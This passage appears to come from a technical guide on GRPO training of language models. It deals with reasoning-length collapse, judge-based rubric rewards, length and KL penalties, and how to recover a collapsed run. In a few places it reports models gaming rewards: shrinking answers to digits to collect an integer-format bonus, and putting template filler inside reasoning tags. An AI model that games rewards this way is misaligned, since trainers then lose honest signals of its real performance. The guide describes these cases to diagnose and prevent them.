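A judge model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, produces the rubric score. Before training, it processes each audio clip and writes five yes-or-no criteria for good reasoning, such as whether the response identifies the footsteps that show where a recording was made. At each training step, it compares the eight rollouts for a question, proposes up to three new criteria, and marks every rollout. The program drops any criterion that all the rollouts pass or all fail, since it cannot affect the advantages. It keeps at most five of the rest, with priority for those that split the group most evenly. New criteria made up about 35% of those in use early in training and about 60% at the end.

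| Reward | Response length during training | MMAU (%) | MMAR (%) | MMSU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 65.2 | 56.7 | 60.6 |
| Outcome only (plain GRPO) | Fell to nearly zero | 75.2 | 62.2 | 63.1 |
| Outcome and rubrics | Grew without limit | 77.2 | 64.6 | 65.2 |
| Outcome, rubrics and length penalty | Stayed in a narrow band | 78.0 | 65.8 | 65.9 |

Plain GRPO still beat the starting model on all three benchmarks, by 10 points on MMAU, even though these scores come from the last checkpoint, when responses had almost disappeared. The full reward added about 3 more points. Some of that gain may have come from rubric criteria that taught the model to process the audio more carefully, rather than from longer responses. No run kept responses long without rubrics, so the two effects can't be separated.

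The reward weights explain why the length stays steady. Every 256 tokens of reasoning lower the reward by 0.15, and meeting a criterion that carries 35% of the rubric score raises it by 0.175, which offsets about 300 tokens. Reasoning therefore grows only while it satisfies new criteria. But with the same weights, a wrong answer can score higher than a correct one. A wrong answer that meets every criterion in 50 tokens gets 0.72, while a correct answer that uses 1,024 tokens and meets none gets 0.55. Raising the rubric weight from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered all three benchmark scores.

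The remedy also depends heavily on the judge. When the weaker GPT-audio-1.5 wrote the criteria and marked responses against them, accuracy fell below plain GRPO's. A trainer should test a judge on stored responses before training with it, and budget for calling it on every group at every step.

### A length reward that failed in both directions

Rewarding length directly takes less computation than judging the reasoning, but its effect is harder to predict. In *Reasoning Under 1 Billion*, Le, Do and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct by GRPO with several rewards. One was a *cosine reward*, which changes with answer length along part of a cosine curve. In its usual form, it favours short correct answers over long correct ones and penalises short wrong answers more than long wrong ones.

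On GSM8K, responses reached the 200-token limit early in training while none of the other rewards improved. On AI-MO, a harder set of mathematics problems with a 300-token limit, responses collapsed toward short ones. One would expect the opposite from the reward's design, because a small model gets more hard problems wrong, so the reward should push it toward longer answers on them. Le and colleagues do not explain the difference. The two experiments also used different format rewards and different numbers of passes through the data, so the dataset may not be the only cause.

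Plain GRPO also shortened responses on GSM8K, probably because the trainers had added a reward for responses containing an integer. That reward spiked as the responses shrank to little more than digits. The sensible fix is to remove such a bonus or give it only when the answer is correct. Manning's *Improving GRPO for reinforcement learning*, a textbook chapter, warns that a format reward can divert training from correctness and may need careful weighting or conditions.

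Le and colleagues' alternative, Memory-R+, stores successful and failed responses as vectors. For each new response, it finds the stored question most similar to the current one (or several such questions) and calculates two rewards:

$$R_{\text{exploit}} = -\lVert a - c \rVert, \qquad R_{\text{explore}} = 1 - \max_{f}\,\cos(a, f)$$

Here $a$ is the new response's vector, $c$ is the average of the retrieved successes, and $f$ ranges over the retrieved failures. The program rescales each reward against its recent values and adds both to the ordinary reward. The policy therefore receives a higher reward when its response resembles earlier successes and differs from earlier failures.

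Le and colleagues report no collapse in any Memory-R+ run across three small models, though a version without the exploration reward sometimes had length problems. After training on GSM8K, accuracy at the last checkpoint averaged 33.7% over three seeds with Memory-R+, compared with 29.4% with the cosine reward, 27.5% with plain GRPO and 27.8% before training.

Memory-R+ rewards similarity to stored responses but does not train on them again, so it can favour reasoning only while the policy still produces some. It also keeps only the 100 most recent responses to each question. In a long training run, short successful responses could fill that store, and the reward would then favour short responses.

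### Setting a minimum length

One way to set a minimum length is to penalize any response with fewer than, say, 50 reasoning tokens. If length doesn't affect the reward above that threshold, the reward doesn't encourage further growth. The danger is that the model will reach the minimum with filler, and *MT-R1-Zero* (2025) gives some evidence of this risk. In its translation experiments, any response without the required reasoning and translation tags received a reward of −3, but Llama 3.1 models and Tower, a family of translation models, often put only minimal or template text between the reasoning tags. A minimum length might only have made them write more of that text.

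The same work suggests that some tasks don't need a minimum length. On a metric that estimates translation quality, Qwen2.5-7B scored 70.81 for Chinese-to-English translation after training with reasoning and 70.78 after training without it. Forcing long reasoning there would use more compute for almost no gain.

A trainer can instead prevent the sampler from choosing the end token before token 50. The training code must then calculate token probabilities under the same restriction, or its ratios will compare different distributions. The policy may also stop early again when the restriction is removed after training.

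### What the KL penalty does to length

The effect of a stronger KL penalty on length depends on where the algorithm applies it. In PPO, the penalty is summed over every token of a response. Suppose the starting model skips its reasoning 1% of the time. A policy that always skips it, and otherwise answers as before, has a KL divergence of $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$ from the starting model, however long the missing reasoning was. A policy that still reasons, but diverges by an average of 0.01 per token, reaches a total of 5 over 500 tokens, so the penalty is slightly lower for dropping the reasoning. At 0.001 per token, the total would be only 0.5, and the penalty would be lower for keeping it. A summed penalty can therefore discourage the policy from dropping its reasoning early in a run, when it has drifted little, and encourage it to do so later.

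Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe the same asymmetry in *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis*. A reasoning attempt of several hundred tokens adds several hundred terms to the KL penalty, while the decision to stop adds one. They conclude that the penalty tightly constrains what the model writes and leaves its decision to stop relatively free. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) makes a related argument about models trained on the majority vote of their own answers, where changing only the final answer incurs a smaller penalty than changing the reasoning as well. Neither argument is a test of length collapse. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that some systems divide the KL total by sequence length, which removes the extra penalty on long responses.

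Both theoretical papers apply this argument to GRPO, but it does not fit the version in *DeepSeekMath*. That version puts the KL estimate in the loss, where each term adjusts only the probability of its own token, so the penalty on later tokens does not discourage the model from starting to reason. Moving the penalty into the reward does discourage it, and some checking of the code is needed to tell which version an implementation uses.

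Once a collapse is under way, GRPO's version of the KL penalty also relies on the few responses that still contain reasoning to reverse it. The pull on a sampled token's log-probability is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta - 1$. Suppose the policy now opens with its answer 99% of the time, up from 1% in the starting model. A sampled bare answer has a pull of −0.99, and a sampled response with reasoning has a pull of +98. After weighting these by how often each occurs and how much each can shift the choice, about 99% of the expected push back toward reasoning comes from the 1% of responses that still contain it. If the batch contains no such responses, almost nothing pushes the policy back.

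*MT-R1-Zero* reports that a KL penalty tended to restrict the range of response lengths the policy explored, so the researchers set its coefficient to zero. Length then fell rapidly and later rose gradually while translation quality improved. This suggests that a penalty can slow a useful recovery as well as a harmful fall. However, the translation reward was not exact match, and in earlier preference-training experiments by Singhal and colleagues, tripling the coefficient changed length substantially on one dataset and hardly at all on another.

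In both the audio run and the single-geometry-problem run, the model stopped producing reasoning despite a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001. These runs are weak evidence that a stronger penalty would fail, because at 0.001 even a summed divergence of 4.6 would reduce the reward by less than 0.005.

A strong KL penalty can also prevent useful learning. In *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025) trained a small model on simple arithmetic and found that a few "critical tokens" strongly affected the outcome. Weakening the penalty on those tokens made training more efficient. The token that starts either the reasoning or the answer may be critical in the same way. A trainer could try to prevent a collapse by strengthening the penalty only on that token, but this is untested.

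According to Manning's chapter, the KL penalty can contribute to a collapse when rewards vanish and it becomes the main training signal, and several recent systems for mathematics omit it. The KL coefficient should therefore be raised only while most batches still contain groups with mixed rewards.

### Why late repair is hard

Once only one response in 1,000 contains long reasoning, a group of eight has a $1 - 0.999^8 \approx 0.8\%$ chance of including one, which amounts to about one such group per step in a batch of 128 groups. At one response in 100,000, such a group would appear about once every 100 steps. Larger groups help little, because even at one in 1,000, a group would need 693 rollouts to have an even chance of including a response with long reasoning.

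Even when a long response is sampled, it doesn't always help reverse the collapse. Suppose responses with reasoning are right 70% of the time and bare answers 45% of the time. In a group with one reasoned response and seven bare answers, the reasoned response gets an average advantage of +0.47. But it is wrong 30% of the time, and the update then usually makes reasoning rarer. The other 127 groups reinforce whichever bare answers happen to be right.

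Restoring the old reward or removing a length penalty at this stage may change very little, because the reward cannot reinforce reasoning until the policy starts producing it again.

### Three ways to restore the reasoning

Returning to an earlier checkpoint is usually the best choice. It restores the reasoning at once and loses only the training since that point. The checkpoint should come from before the share of responses with empty reasoning began to rise, which may be well before accuracy fell. The trainer should also restore the optimiser's state from that step. Otherwise, the optimiser's running averages will still reflect the updates that shortened responses.

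The cause of the collapse also has to be removed before training resumes. Verma's search-agent run collapsed a second time because doubling the token limit had not removed it.

If the starting model is the only healthy checkpoint, supervised retraining can restore reasoning without starting over. The trainer samples responses from the starting model, keeps the correct ones with sound reasoning, and fine-tunes the collapsed policy on them until it reasons about as often as it did before the collapse. The examples should include both short and long solutions, or the policy may learn to pad easy answers.

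The research-forecasting study indirectly supports supervised retraining, because only the policies first trained on written reasons kept their reasoning, though that training came before any collapse. Similar preparation under log-probability rewards also preserved some reasoning but did not improve predictions much. Supervised retraining can therefore restore the habit of reasoning without making it useful, and it may erase some of what the policy had learned.

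A trainer could also put stored long rollouts into the current groups, but GRPO's probability ratio shrinks the updates for tokens that have become unlikely. Suppose a stored response's opening token had a probability of 0.99 when it was sampled and has a probability of 0.001 now. The ratio is about 0.001, so the token that most needs reinforcement gets about a thousandth of the normal update. Clipping does not correct this, because when the advantage is positive, GRPO uses the smaller of the clipped and unclipped terms, which here is the unclipped one.

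Setting the ratio to 1 restores the full update, but the method then becomes a kind of supervised training weighted by the advantage. Storing only correct long responses would also create an artificial length gap in favour of long answers, so the store should include wrong long ones too. These complications make stored rollouts better suited to preventing the loss of reasoning than to reversing it.

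### A run whose median length has halved

Suppose the median response length falls from 300 tokens to 150 by step 200 while the training reward keeps rising. The trainer pauses the run, saves its current state, and compares the policy with the starting model on the same held-out questions. The comparison should include both exact-match and judge scores, results for easy and hard questions, the share of responses with empty reasoning for each question type, and the length of correct responses for each prompt. The trainer also repeats the two length forecasts on a checkpoint from early in the decline.

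| Result | Action |
|---|---|
| Accuracy holds on hard questions, and responses have lost only repetition or text after the answer | Continue, and repeat the comparison every 20 steps |
| Accuracy holds, but many responses have no reasoning | Continue if only answers matter; otherwise go back and reward the reasoning |
| Exact match falls, but the judge's score holds | Read the answers that now fail, then fix the matching rule or answer extraction |
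| Accuracy falls, and skipping is concentrated in guessable questions | Go back, then reword or remove those questions |
| Accuracy falls, and a length or format reward rose as responses shrank | Go back, then remove that reward or pay it only for correct answers |
| Accuracy falls, and only the forecast that divides by length predicts shortening | Go back, then change how the loss averages tokens |
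| Accuracy falls, and both forecasts predict shortening | Go back, then add problems that need reasoning or reward its quality |
| Accuracy falls, and no healthy checkpoint remains | Retrain on reasoned answers, then fix the cause before resuming |

In this invented run, the judge scores both models on 500 hard questions. The policy gets 67 wrong that the starting model answered correctly, and 32 right that the starting model missed. Accuracy is down by 7 points, with a standard error of about 2, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. Half of the training questions have four options and the rest are open. The policy skips its reasoning on 80% of the four-option questions and 4% of the open ones, or 42% overall. The reward has no length term.

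The trainer therefore returns to step 100, where only 2% of responses skipped their reasoning, and rewrites the multiple-choice questions as open ones. Nothing else changes, so the next 20 steps test whether the answer options were the main cause. If skipping stays near 2% and the judge's score on hard questions recovers, the run can continue. If skipping rises again, the options were not the main cause, and the trainer should go back to step 100 and repeat the length forecasts on the new questions before changing the loss or the reward.
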